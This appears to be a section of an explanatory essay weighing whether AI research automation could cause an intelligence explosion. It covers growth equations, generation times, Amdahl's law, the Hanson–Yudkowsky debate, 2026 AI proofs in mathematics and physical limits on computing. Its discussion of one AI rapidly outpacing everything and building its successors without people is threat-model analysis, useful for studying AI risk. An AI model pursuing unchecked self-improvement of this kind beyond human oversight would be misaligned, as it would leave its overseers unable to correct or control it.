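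### From the equation to a forecast

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson use a model of this kind in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They assume that AI can replace any remote research worker at the leading AI companies, and ask whether better software could then speed up progress by itself. They estimate the return to research, r, by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research inputs have grown. If efficiency doubles more than once for every doubling of research, r is above one. They conclude that full automation could cause an intelligence explosion through the software loop alone. The argument assumes full automation, so it can't be used to estimate how likely that is or when it will come.

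In a follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) guess that there is about a 60 per cent chance that the explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would fit in more than ten. They are counting in recent years of progress, which came from growing compute as well as better software, but the explosion would have to match them with software alone. Three years of progress in one would be an intelligence explosion only in a mild sense, and even two of the people who take the idea most seriously think ten years in one is unlikely.

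Chan and colleagues, including Eth and Davidson, estimate how quickly progress might accelerate after full automation. They set λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, the averages of estimates for three areas of AI research in Ho and Whitfill's 2025 post *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, which itself calls the data weak. With these values, each doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate for the compute needed in training, progress would reach ten times today's pace after about 17 months.

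A λ of 1.40 is odd, because it means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. Jones's model has λ at 1 or below, since researchers duplicate each other's work. But the result doesn't depend much on λ. With λ reduced to 1 and r unchanged, the tenfold speed-up arrives after about 23 months instead of 17.

A more important issue is that the estimates measure A by training efficiency, whereas the copying argument depends on inference efficiency, the amount of compute it takes to run a researcher. More efficient training gives a company a better AI rather than more copies of the old one. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to training efficiency, but call this assumption potentially questionable. They also note that past software progress came while compute was growing quickly, and some of it may have depended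 on that growth. If so, the return to research with a fixed stock of chips would be lower than the historical figures suggest. However, most estimates ignore improvements made after a model's initial training, and including them would raise the estimated return.

In the example, improvements must also come very quickly. The third doubling takes about two and a half months and the ninth about two weeks, but a single large training run can now take three months or more. So most of the gains would have to come without training a new model from scratch, or training would have to become much shorter. Chan and colleagues suggest improving one model repeatedly after its initial training and using more efficient training methods, but they say it is unclear how far either can go.

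The paper's treatment of the other obstacles is also cautious. The evidence on whether experiments would run short of compute is mixed. Data may be less of a problem in AI research, where AI can test a change and see the result, than in biology, where real experiments are slow. For tasks that resist automation, the paper relies on a theoretical result by Davidson and other economists, which shows that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle overcome such bottlenecks. It has no data on which tasks would resist automation. The paper concludes that there is a coherent path to an explosion, that this path fits the existing evidence, and that the productivity gains from AI haven't yet reached the necessary threshold. This is a good reason to take the possibility seriously, but it falls well short of showing that an explosion is likely, and the paper doesn't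 claim that it is.

### What AI researchers think

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, and nine were at universities. Only two clearly dismissed the premise that AI could achieve recursive self-improvement.

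Sixteen of the interviews, however, contain technical reasons to doubt explosive growth. Eleven people mentioned compute as a possible limit and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. Two of them thought AI could easily produce plenty of ideas but would have difficulty telling the good ones from the bad. A doctoral student added that nobody, even with decades of experience, can reliably recognise a revolutionary idea in advance. One researcher at a leading company argued that once a model can judge its own answers, human time stops being a constraint.

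People at the companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, whereas academics more often saw major obstacles. Company researchers said they had seen earlier objections proved wrong. Academics pointed to decades of broken promises in AI, and sceptics added that companies have a financial reason to exaggerate. Both explanations are plausible, but neither is evidence about the value of r. The split wasn't complete, since one professor saw no obstacle to automating a doctoral student's work and one company researcher expected the change to be gradual rather than sudden.

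The study can't show what AI researchers in general believe. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, of whom 25 accepted. They found some of the 25 by searching for papers on recursive self-improvement and others through contacts made in a training programme for AI safety research. They also defined an intelligence explosion as exponential growth in capabilities that eventually continues without human help. In the growth equation, exponential growth is the borderline case, with r equal to one, so someone could accept that definition without expecting progress to accelerate. The interviews are also already dated. Participants spoke of systems that could handle software tasks of an hour or two, but a year later Chan and colleagues described AI completing research tasks that take experts hours to days.

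### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

Ord accepts that AI research may accelerate, but argues that the usual equation makes a singularity look much too easy to reach. In that equation, the growth of A depends on a power of A, so any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that with other functions, growth can be faster than exponential and still be finite at every date.

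His counterexample is dA/dt = A·log(A). The percentage growth rate is log(A), which rises without limit, so A eventually overtakes every exponential. But each doubling of A adds only a fixed amount to log(A). If the growth rate is 1 during the first doubling, it is about 2 during the second, 3 during the third and 4 during the fourth, so these later doublings take roughly 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 as long as the first.

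Those fractions shrink, but their sum grows without limit. It takes more than 12,000 doublings for the total to pass ten times the length of the first doubling. At any given time, the process has completed only a finite number of doublings, so A is still finite. With β = 0.8, by comparison, infinitely many doublings fit into 7.7 times the length of the first. In the A·log(A) case, A grows doubly exponentially, meaning that its exponent grows exponentially.

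Ord suggests this could happen if, for example, each AI researcher becomes slightly more productive as the others share more results, in proportion to the logarithm of the number of researchers. He admits the case is narrow, since a little duplicated work or extra difficulty would prevent it. He says the case would be an interesting footnote if continuous equations fully described the process.

### The time it takes to go round the loop

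But in a laboratory, someone has to find an improvement, test it and build it into a working system before it helps with the next one. The growth equation assumes instead that feedback is continuous, with every tiny gain in efficiency immediately helping with the next. Ord calls the time for one trip round the loop the generation time.

Suppose each trip around the loop takes three months and adds A² to A, starting from 2. A is 2 + 4 = 6 after one trip, 42 after two, 1,806 after three, and about 3.3 million after a year. The continuous version of this rule, dA/dt = A², reaches infinity after six and a half weeks, halfway through the first trip, because it assumes that gains start producing further gains immediately rather than after the trip ends.

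A steeper rule wouldn't change this. With a fixed generation time, only a finite number of trips fit before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so the total is finite. The same holds if the generation time varies but never falls below some minimum. In either case, a singularity is impossible no matter how much AI improves on each trip.

A singularity requires generation times to approach zero quickly enough for infinitely many trips around the loop to fit into a finite time. If the times are 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, they add up to 2, and A reaches infinity even if each trip adds only one unit to it. This is how the earlier example of AI researchers who double their own computers' speed reaches infinity in four years.

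Whether the loop produces a singularity depends far more on how quickly the trips get shorter than on how much each one achieves. Ord shows this with two cases. In one, the nth trip takes 1/n of the time of the first and multiplies A by 2^A, but there is no singularity because A never reaches infinity in finite time. In the other, the nth trip takes 1/n^1.01 of the time of the first, which is only slightly shorter, and adds just 1/n to A, yet A reaches infinity in finite time.

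The generation time, which is how long one loop takes, is easy to confuse with the doubling time. If every loop takes three months but AI gains one doubling in the first, two in the second and four in the third, the doubling time falls from three months to about three weeks. The generation time is still three months, so there can be no singularity.

### How short the loop can get

Loops that change more of the system generally take longer. An AI can take only seconds to redesign its own scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools and organises its work. But Ord expects that loop to run out of improvements quickly if the model itself stays the same. Better methods for a model's initial training take months to produce benefits. Replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips would take decades.

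Better methods can shorten training. If a method needs half the compute, a company can train an equally good model in half the time on the same chips, or train for as long as before and get a better model. It can't get the full benefit of both, so a company that always wants the best possible model may never get a much shorter loop.

Experiments set another limit. More AI researchers can run more experiments at once, if there are enough chips, but some questions only arise from the results of earlier experiments. Chan and colleagues likewise point out that, in research generally, some problems must be solved in sequence and hardware can only operate so fast. If improvement depends on new chips, the loop also has to wait for them to be manufactured.

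None of this establishes how short the generation time can get. It might fall from a year to a month, or to a few days, before something stops it. Ord thinks the generation time is highly unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero, which seems right, since even a very fast researcher has to wait for experiments to run. His argument is therefore much stronger against a singularity than against an explosion in the looser sense.

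### Fast growth with a limit on its speed

Ord describes a course he finds quite plausible. At first, people do the research and AI improves exponentially at a human pace. As AI takes over more of the work, the time between generations falls and growth becomes faster than exponential. Eventually that time stops falling. If each generation still improves AI by the same proportion, growth is exponential again, but much faster than before. Later, AI approaches some ceiling and growth levels off.

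If each trip around the loop doubles A and the generation time falls from a year to a month, A goes from doubling once a year to doubling twelve times, which makes it 4,096 times larger by the end of the year. Once the generation time settles at a month, progress no longer speeds up in percentage terms, so self-sustaining acceleration has ended, but growth that fast would still worry the people living through it.

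This example assumes that every trip continues to double A, but even with a floor on the generation time, that depends on how λ compares with β. If ideas get harder to find too quickly, as with β = 1.25, each trip improves A by a smaller percentage than the last, and progress slows even if the trips are short. With β = 0.8, each trip improves A by a larger percentage than the last, so growth keeps accelerating at a fixed generation time, although it never reaches infinity. Ord's criticism therefore doesn't refute the main claim that a loop can sustain its own acceleration for as long as r stays above one.

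Ord's analysis changes what would count as evidence of a singularity. If some measure of AI capability grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after, the usual equation would suggest that it would soon reach infinity. But if the growth rate kept rising by 10 percentage points a month, the measure would rise about 300-fold in a year and never become infinite. Ord warns that this kind of growth, or even a constant multiple of today's pace, could still be dangerously fast. He suggests that governments might require the leading companies to report their generation times, especially for initial training and for later training on problems whose answers a computer can check.

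## The case that superhuman AI arrives well before full self-improvement

An AI can outperform the best human experts at a job without being able to build another AI. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could only play chess, and people designed every part of it. Those who expect superhuman AI well before full recursive self-improvement think AI might similarly surpass human experts in nearly every field while the companies that make it still need human researchers to build the next version.

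### What each milestone requires

AI now improves because human researchers, with growing help from AI, find better methods, and companies train new models with more compute. If this keeps working, the argument goes, AI will pass the best experts in one field after another. This doesn't require a loop gain above one, because new chips, money and staff from outside the loop keep driving progress.

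Full RSI is more demanding, because AI has to do all the work. It has to decide which research directions deserve scarce compute, plan experiments, run some of them for weeks, recognise misleading results and gather new training data. If AI still needs people for any of these, full RSI hasn't happened, however good it is at the others.

How much harder full recursive self-improvement (RSI) is than superhuman AI depends on what counts as building a successor. The widest definition includes making the chips, which means running mines, factories and power stations without people. An AI that could do all that would already match human experts in many fields, so full RSI in this sense could hardly come long before superhuman AI. On a narrower definition, AI only has to design, train and test its successor, using chips that people supply. Most of the disagreement is about this narrower case, where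 the order is much less obvious.

Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish between when AI could replace human researchers and when it actually does. They call AI research automatable once AI can make improvements at least as good as human researchers can, at the same cost. A company might keep its researchers after that point because of regulation or slow adoption. This would delay full RSI, but the delay would not be evidence about the limits of AI.

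So far this shows only that superhuman AI could arrive before full self-improvement. If the stalling view is right and each gain costs far more than the last, human-led research might run out of money before AI becomes superhuman in most fields, and then AI would reach neither milestone.

### The slowest part sets the pace

The rule that one slow tenth limits research to a tenfold speed-up, Amdahl's law, goes back to an argument that the computer engineer Gene Amdahl made in 1967 about machines with many processors. If a fraction p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

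1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a research project takes 100 days and AI makes 90 days of the work ten times faster. Those 90 days shrink to 9 and the other 10 stay the same, so the project takes 19 days, which is about 5.3 times faster. Even if the 90 days shrank to nothing, the project would still take 10 days.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up if that share becomes 10 times faster | If it becomes 100 times faster | If it becomes instantaneous |
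|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 91 | 1,000 |

Even so, a tenfold speed-up could be enough to produce superhuman AI before full RSI. If superhuman AI in nearly all fields were 20 years away at the earlier pace, a laboratory that made nine tenths of the work instantaneous would get there in two years, as long as nothing else held it up. RSI would still be incomplete, because people would be doing the last tenth of the work.

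By the same arithmetic, humans might not keep doing the last tenth of the work for long. Making the first half of the work instantaneous doubles the speed of research, and so does raising that share from 98 to 99 per cent. Each remaining task becomes more valuable to automate as the others disappear, so a company would put its best people and AI onto it. A laboratory with cheap AI labour might also rearrange the work, trying every promising direction instead of waiting for a senior researcher to choose one, though that would use more compute.

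Cunningham and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the algorithms themselves. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. The costs add up, so if the two processes have efficiencies A₁ and A₂, the overall efficiency A follows from

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Suppose a job takes 100 units of compute, split evenly between two processes. Making the second process ten times more efficient cuts the total to 55, and making it a hundred times more efficient cuts it to 50.5. Overall efficiency can't more than double until someone also improves the first process. The paper's term for the result is a "growth spurt", and from inside a company the early part of one might look just like the start of an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking an improvement takes few resources, such as reducing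 the compute needed to run a finished model. They expect it to help less with designing new model architectures, where checking takes far more.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky on small teams

The economist Robin Hanson thinks improvement comes from too many sources for one system to produce it alone. In 2008 he debated this with Yudkowsky, who expected "a fast, local increase in capability". As quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, Yudkowsky meant that one AI would become far smarter than anything else within weeks or hours.

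In a post collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), Hanson imagines a company called UberTool, whose tools all help to improve one another. It keeps the improvements to itself and plans to emerge only when it can dominate most industries. Hanson asks what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that a team could use computers to build tools for building better tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team understood where computing was going better than almost anyone, yet it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubts that seeing modern software in advance would have helped the team much, because most tools need "thousands of small insights" as well as a few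 key ones, and the small ones usually accumulate from a large community of builders and users.

Hanson expects intelligence to be fragmented in the same way. In a conversation recorded by Open Philanthropy (2016), he pointed out that better software had given Google a large advantage in its own industry but not in every other industry. Similarly, a key insight in one area wouldn't immediately make an AI better at everything else. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes a passage from his book about the scenario he doubts, in which a small team with one AI system and tiny resources finds a single big innovation in software architecture and quickly builds on it. Hanson does expect machines to eventually be better than people at most mental work, but he thinks they would get there field by field, through the efforts of many organisations. A single AI could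 replace that whole network only very late, in his view.

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak. He used "recursivity" to mean the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. A mouse makes an engineer a little quicker but no smarter, whereas an AI that improves its own thinking changes the thing that does the improving. Yudkowsky believed that recursivity, along with early wins making later ones easier, explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not. Hanson wasn't sure he understood the concept and didn't see why AIs would have more of a cumulative advantage than human teams with tools.

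Eighteen years later the evidence is mixed. Hanson was right that small teams with tiny resources would not produce the leading systems. These come from large companies, whose models perform at similar levels. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a page about the model that the company released in November 2026, reports that Fable 5.2 scored 69.9 per cent on one programming test, compared with 65.5 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 61.2 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

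The idea that intelligence is fragmented like an economy has held up less well. Fable 5.2, a single general model, beat its predecessor on every test for which the page gives both scores, including tests of programming, web search, reading charts and controlling simulated robots. Some of the gains may have come from separate training for each kind of task, which would be closer to what Hanson expected.

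### Superhuman mathematics

By autumn 2026, AI was producing superhuman results in mathematics while people still took part in AI research. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts covering 372 groups of results from an unreleased model, according to *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* in The Indian Express. The results included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on a standard approximation method is extremely hard.

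The computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a Unique Games proof for as long as he had known her. She found that the AI's proof relied on a completely new and bizarre construction. The proof is also written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reported that three other researchers had heard rumours of an AI proof and hurried to publish a milestone of their own.

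Nearly all the results came from one AI agent responding to one prompt. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took as much compute as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. But people set the roughly 4,000 problems, and the model presumably failed on most of them, since they led to only 722 manuscripts.

A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed six weeks later. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that certain points where the zeta function equals zero all lie on a single line, which would reveal a great deal about how the prime numbers are distributed. A research version of Anthropic's Claude had already tried and failed to prove this, though Anthropic reported that it raised the share of those points proven to lie on the line from 41.6 to 67.2 per cent. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, released a full proof in 17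 million lines of Lean. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof after several independent programs had checked it.

According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*, Anthropic's Levent Alpöge spent about six weeks directing Claude towards certain lines of attack, while Claude proposed and developed the arguments. Alpöge wrote in a note quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". He doesn't yet understand all of the proof. In October OpenAI's model had proved a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating had never expected to see proved in his lifetime. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*,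 Keating called the November proof of the full hypothesis "several orders of magnitude more shocking".

So AI can surpass the best human experts in a field without full RSI. How far this extends to other fields is less clear, because mathematics suits AI unusually well. With Lean, a model can check whether a proof is correct without relying on human judgment. AI's ability is uneven even within mathematics. Moshkovitz found OpenAI's paper on the Unique Games Conjecture impossible to read without help from AI, and many of its citations irrelevant. A human expert who had proved the conjecture could normally explain how.

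### Less than half of freelance work

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on work closer to ordinary jobs, using real projects that freelancers have done for pay. It measures how often people judge the AI's result to be at least as good as the professional's. According to Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 per cent, against 21.3 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8 for GPT-6 Astra. In the month when Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, even the best-scoring AI on the index fell short of the freelancer on most projects.

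Even a perfect score wouldn't mean that an AI was superhuman in nearly all fields. The index compares the AI with one professional rather than the best in the profession, and it covers only work that someone can do remotely.

The scores are rising quickly, however. When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 per cent. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8 per cent, although better software around the model contributed to that. Fable 5.1 scored 17.9 per cent, and its successor scored more than twice that. Companies achieved this without full RSI, which is consistent with the ordering argument.

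Similarly, the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) thinks in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that narrow superintelligence is already here but the self-improvement loop is still much too weak to sustain itself. The economist Noah Smith, who published the essay, is undecided about the loop but expects AI to become strongly superhuman in most or all respects soon. He thinks the AI of 2040 will look "godlike" whether or not an intelligence explosion comes first.

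### Why AI research might come first

Automating AI research helps AI companies build everything else, which gives them a reason to do it before automating other work. According to a post that introduces Naam's essay, OpenAI's Noam Brown said AI's ability to do AI research is the company's top priority by a wide margin, ahead of making models that sell. The companies also know this work well and can let an AI try it without first persuading an outside organization, such as a hospital or a bank, to allow it.

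AI research may also be easier to automate than most expert work. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* says it consists largely of optimising complex software, designing and testing experiments, and building interfaces, and argues that much of this is software engineering. An AI can try to speed up a program, measure the result and repeat the process thousands of times, whereas an AI advising on a company's strategy might wait years for a result and still be unable to tell whether its advice caused it. The essay reports that OpenAI envisions hundreds of thousands of automated research "interns", followed about 15 months later by a fully automated research workforce.

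Lambert says the best researchers balance many measures at once. If he is right, quick feedback on a single number would help AI with only part of their job.

Cunningham and colleagues use a simple model to show how AI research could advance much faster than everything else. They divide AI's abilities into narrow capability, which is useful for improving algorithms, and broad capability, which is useful in the wider economy. Better algorithms raise both, but only narrow capability helps improve the algorithms further. This feedback loop can therefore sustain its own acceleration whatever happens to broad capability.

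Whether broad capability also accelerates depends on how much it gains from better algorithms, and on whether that gain shrinks over time. Let E be the percentage by which the rate of algorithmic progress, dA/dt, increases when algorithmic efficiency, A, rises by 1 per cent. Research accelerates if E is greater than one. Let S be the percentage change in the elasticity of broad capability to A for the same rise. Broad capability accelerates only if E + S is greater than one.

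Suppose E is 1.2 and S is −0.3, which add up to 0.9. After ten doublings of algorithmic efficiency, algorithms improve four times as fast, in percentage terms, as they did at the start. But each percentage gain does only an eighth as much for broad capability, so broad capability grows at half its original rate. People outside the AI companies might see progress slow during an explosion in AI research.

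S could be negative if AI had enough data to surpass people at optimising algorithms but not at other practical work. Cunningham and colleagues don't estimate S for AI capability in general, but they guess that the equivalent figure is close to zero, because scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen steadily with each multiplication of training compute. That would let overall capability keep up with the algorithms. But benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to mark, so they may be a poor guide to performance on other tasks.

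The paper calls its clean division between narrow and broad a strong simplification. The narrow acceleration it describes would probably include much of mathematics and programming as well as AI research, since all three are relatively easy to check. The proofs of October and November therefore support both orders. AI surpassed human mathematicians before full RSI, but in the kind of work most like the easily checked parts of AI research.

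AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, has AI mastering AI research before it surpasses people in most other fields. The first milestone is a superhuman coder, which is as good as the best programmer at a leading AI company but faster, and cheap enough to run in many copies. Next is a superhuman AI researcher, which can do all the mental work in AI research. Then comes a superintelligent AI researcher, which is far better than the best human researcher, and finally artificial superintelligence, which outperforms people at every mental task. In the scenario, the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and the rest follow within about a year, because each milestone speeds up the research needed for the next. AI still surpasses people in one field, programming, before it can do all of AI research, so the scenario conflicts with the ordering argument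 only if "superhuman" means better than people in nearly all fields.

The gap between superhuman AI and full self-improvement depends largely on what it takes to choose good research directions. If this takes the same broad judgement as running a business, an AI that could do it would probably be superhuman in many other fields too, and the two milestones would come close together. If an AI can learn it from quick feedback on experiments, AI research could be automated while much other work still needed people. A long period in which AI beats experts in nearly every other field but still can't do AI research seems the least likely outcome, because companies are trying so hard to automate that research. "Well before" is therefore the weakest part of the claim, at least if full self-improvement doesn't include making chips.

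### What the forecasters predicted

Published forecasts mostly address either superhuman AI or full self-improvement, not which will come first. In 2026, Jack Clark put the chance of a model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60 per cent, but he did not say whether AI would already be superhuman in other fields.

*Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a 2025 pilot study by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reports forecasts of the chance that three years' worth of AI progress would fit into one by 2029. The median was 20 per cent among experts and 8 per cent among superforecasters, people with exceptional records at predicting events.

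These numbers don't contradict Clark's, because research can speed up without full RSI, and full RSI can be slow. By Amdahl's law, research would go three times as fast if two thirds of the work became instantaneous and the rest took as long as before.

The METR forecasts also predate the mathematical proofs of 2026 and the jump in Remote Labor Index scores. Naam, who doubts that an explosion is near, concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. Clark made his forecast with more recent information, but he co-founded a company that benefits when investors believe such predictions.

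## How far away the physical limits are

Every self-improvement loop must end because energy is finite. The available estimates are rough, but they put that limit very far away. The distance matters because if today's chips and algorithms were already near the limit, it would hardly matter whether the loop gain was above or below one.

### The energy cost of erasing a bit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, worked out that erasing information requires a minimum amount of energy. A memory cell that stores one bit can be in either of two states. Resetting it to zero erases the information about which state it was in, and the laws of thermodynamics require this erasure to release heat into the surroundings. The minimum is kT ln 2 per bit, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature that is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule can erase at most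 about 3 × 10²⁰ bits.

Forethought applies this to the arithmetic that AI chips do. An operation that turns two 8-bit numbers into one discards eight bits, and the intermediate steps discard a few more. At ten bits per operation, the ceiling is 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. Chips performed about 10¹³ operations per joule when Forethought made the estimate in February 2025, so they could in principle become about three million times more efficient. Forethought cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that chips of the present kind could become only about 200 times more efficient.

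Ten bits is optimistic, because an ordinary circuit for multiplying two 8-bit numbers contains hundreds of logic gates. If each gate discarded about one bit, the ceiling would be about thirty times lower, which would still leave room for a 100,000-fold improvement. On the other hand, Landauer's limit applies only to operations that erase information. A reversible computer, which keeps enough information to run every step backwards, could in theory beat the limit, though Forethought doesn't estimate by how much.

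### Software and power

Better software and more chips would also increase effective compute, which is the amount of compute adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms that use it.

| Source of improvement | Forethought's estimate of the room left |
|---|---|
| Better software | 10 trillion-fold (13 factors of ten) |
| More efficient chips, up to Landauer's limit | about a millionfold (6) |
| More chips, running on solar power collected on Earth | 300,000-fold (5) |
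| More chips again, running on the sun's entire output | a further billionfold (9) |

The first three rows multiply to 24 factors of ten, and all four to 33.

The software estimate is the largest of the estimates for Earth and the least reliable. It starts from an estimate that the brain uses about 10²⁴ operations for a lifetime of learning. Forethought assumed that training GPT-6, which OpenAI had not yet released, would take 10²⁹. If an operation is equally useful in both, the AI is 100,000 times less efficient than the brain, or five factors of ten. AI could also become more efficient than the brain, since people spend little of their time on focused study, could learn from better material, and have brains that evolved under biological constraints. For these reasons Forethought adds another 4 to 12 factors of ten, a range taken from a paper that Tom Davidson had not yet published. The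 total is between 9 and 17, and 13 is just the midpoint. The calculation also leaves out whatever evolution built into the brain before birth.

The figure for chip production is based on how much energy is available. AI chips used between 0.1 and 0.3 per cent of the world's electricity, and Forethought supposes this share could rise a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy now captures. Forethought deliberately leaves out who would build the panels and chip factories, and whether anyone would allow it.

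Forethought calls all this a rough research note. But even if software has room for only 9 factors of ten, chips never get beyond the 200-fold improvement, and AI gets no extra power, more than 11 factors of ten would remain.

### What each factor costs

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, estimates that effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year. Compute per dollar rises about 1.5-fold a year, spending on compute 2.5-fold and algorithmic efficiency threefold. At that pace, the 24 factors of ten available on Earth would last 24 years, even if AI never sped up research. But spending that grows 2.5-fold a year is almost 10,000 times higher after a decade, and the physical limits don't determine whether anyone could afford that.

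In the growth equation, the time AI would take to reach the ceiling depends heavily on how much research each improvement takes. Thirteen factors of ten are about 43 doublings of software efficiency. Suppose again that the first doubling takes six months and that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. All 43 doublings would then take just under four years with a return to research of 1.25, but about 4,500 years with a return of 0.8.

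Genewein and colleagues list other physical limits, including the speed of light, how much information fits into a given space, and how long real-world experiments take. They point out that it is hard to tell from these limits whether a particular feat, such as curing ageing, is possible. Like Toby Ord, they expect growth to level off eventually, but they say nobody knows when.

Theorists have defined a maximum for intelligence. The Legg–Hutter score averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks, giving simpler tasks more weight. By definition, a theoretical agent called AIXI gets the highest possible score. No computer can run AIXI or calculate the score, so nobody knows how close current AI is to the maximum. Genewein and colleagues say that brute-force approximations of AIXI need very rapidly growing compute for steady gains, as we would expect if the stalling view were right.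 They still think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least if many systems work together.

### Do hard problems cap self-improvement?

Mathematics sets limits too. No program can determine, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop running. Chen and colleagues describe a formal result that, under certain assumptions, no finite amount of self-modification gets a system past barriers of this kind. But human researchers presumably can't get past these barriers either, and those researchers have improved AI a great deal.

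A more common argument concerns problems that computers can solve in principle but not in any reasonable time. The best-known example is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a list of cities. The number of possible routes grows very rapidly with the number of cities, and nobody knows a method that always finds the shortest one quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem (polynomial time). The problem is NP-hard, which means that a quick method for it would yield a quick method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Whether such a method exists is an open question, known as P versus NP. The investor Keith Adams (2026), in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, argues that hardness in this sense is a sounder basis for judging what AI can do than intuitions about intelligence.

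Ramez Naam used a similar idea against self-improvement in an older essay, but his calculation is wrong. He supposed that designing a mind gets harder with the square of its intelligence, and calculated that an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself. Doubling the design ability multiplies the achievable intelligence by √2, or about 1.4. Naam applied this factor to the team's own intelligence, 1, and got 1.4, which is 70 per cent of the AI's 2, but the team had already achieved 2 by building the AI. Given as much time as the team had, the AI should reach 2 × 1.4, or 2.8.

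In a follow-up, Naam assumed that a mind at level 1 can build one at level 2, and still found that the gains died out. If every generation has the same amount of time and starts from scratch, the levels are 1, 2, 2.8, 3.4, 3.7, and never pass 4. If each generation can build on the work of earlier ones, the square rule is the same as the earlier power law with a factor of four, and intelligence rises in a straight line. Neither case is an explosion, so Naam's conclusion holds despite the mistake. But the square rule was a guess. Complexity theory describes how running time grows with the size of a problem and has no theorem about how hard it is to design a mind.

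The essayist Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, replies that hardness results mostly concern methods that must find the exact best answer in every case, which people rarely need. By 2007, researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.05 per cent of the shortest possible. Training a neural network is also on Gwern's list of supposedly intractable problems, yet companies do it every day because they don't need the best possible network.

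Some problems are also hard in practice. A commenter who studies complexity theory, lazygraduatestudent, agreed with much of Gwern's reply but suggested that AI may never predict chaotic systems well. AI research might contain similar problems. For example, if nobody can predict how a new training method will behave in a large model, a laboratory has to train the model to find out. This would make progress expensive, as it already does for human researchers. To keep improving, an AI only needs shortcuts that are better than its predecessor's, even if they are imperfect.

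### The hypothesis that AI refuted

In October 2026, AI overturned the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption behind many hardness results. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed this hypothesis in 1999. Under it, any method for solving the 3-SAT problem takes time that grows exponentially with the number of variables in the worst case. Each variable in 3-SAT is either true or false, and the task is to find out whether all the conditions in a list can hold at once. A typical condition is "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". With 100 variables, there are about 10³⁰ combinations to try.

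OpenAI published a refutation on 26 October, and Anthropic announced its own within hours. Both companies' models had found their proofs on 16 October, according to GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę*, and both companies checked the proofs in Lean. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) report that the exponent in the new running time grows like n·log log n/√(log n) for n variables. That is only slightly slower than n, but it is enough to refute the hypothesis. Doubling the number of variables still comes close to squaring the running time, so the new algorithms are far from polynomial and leave P versus NP unsettled.

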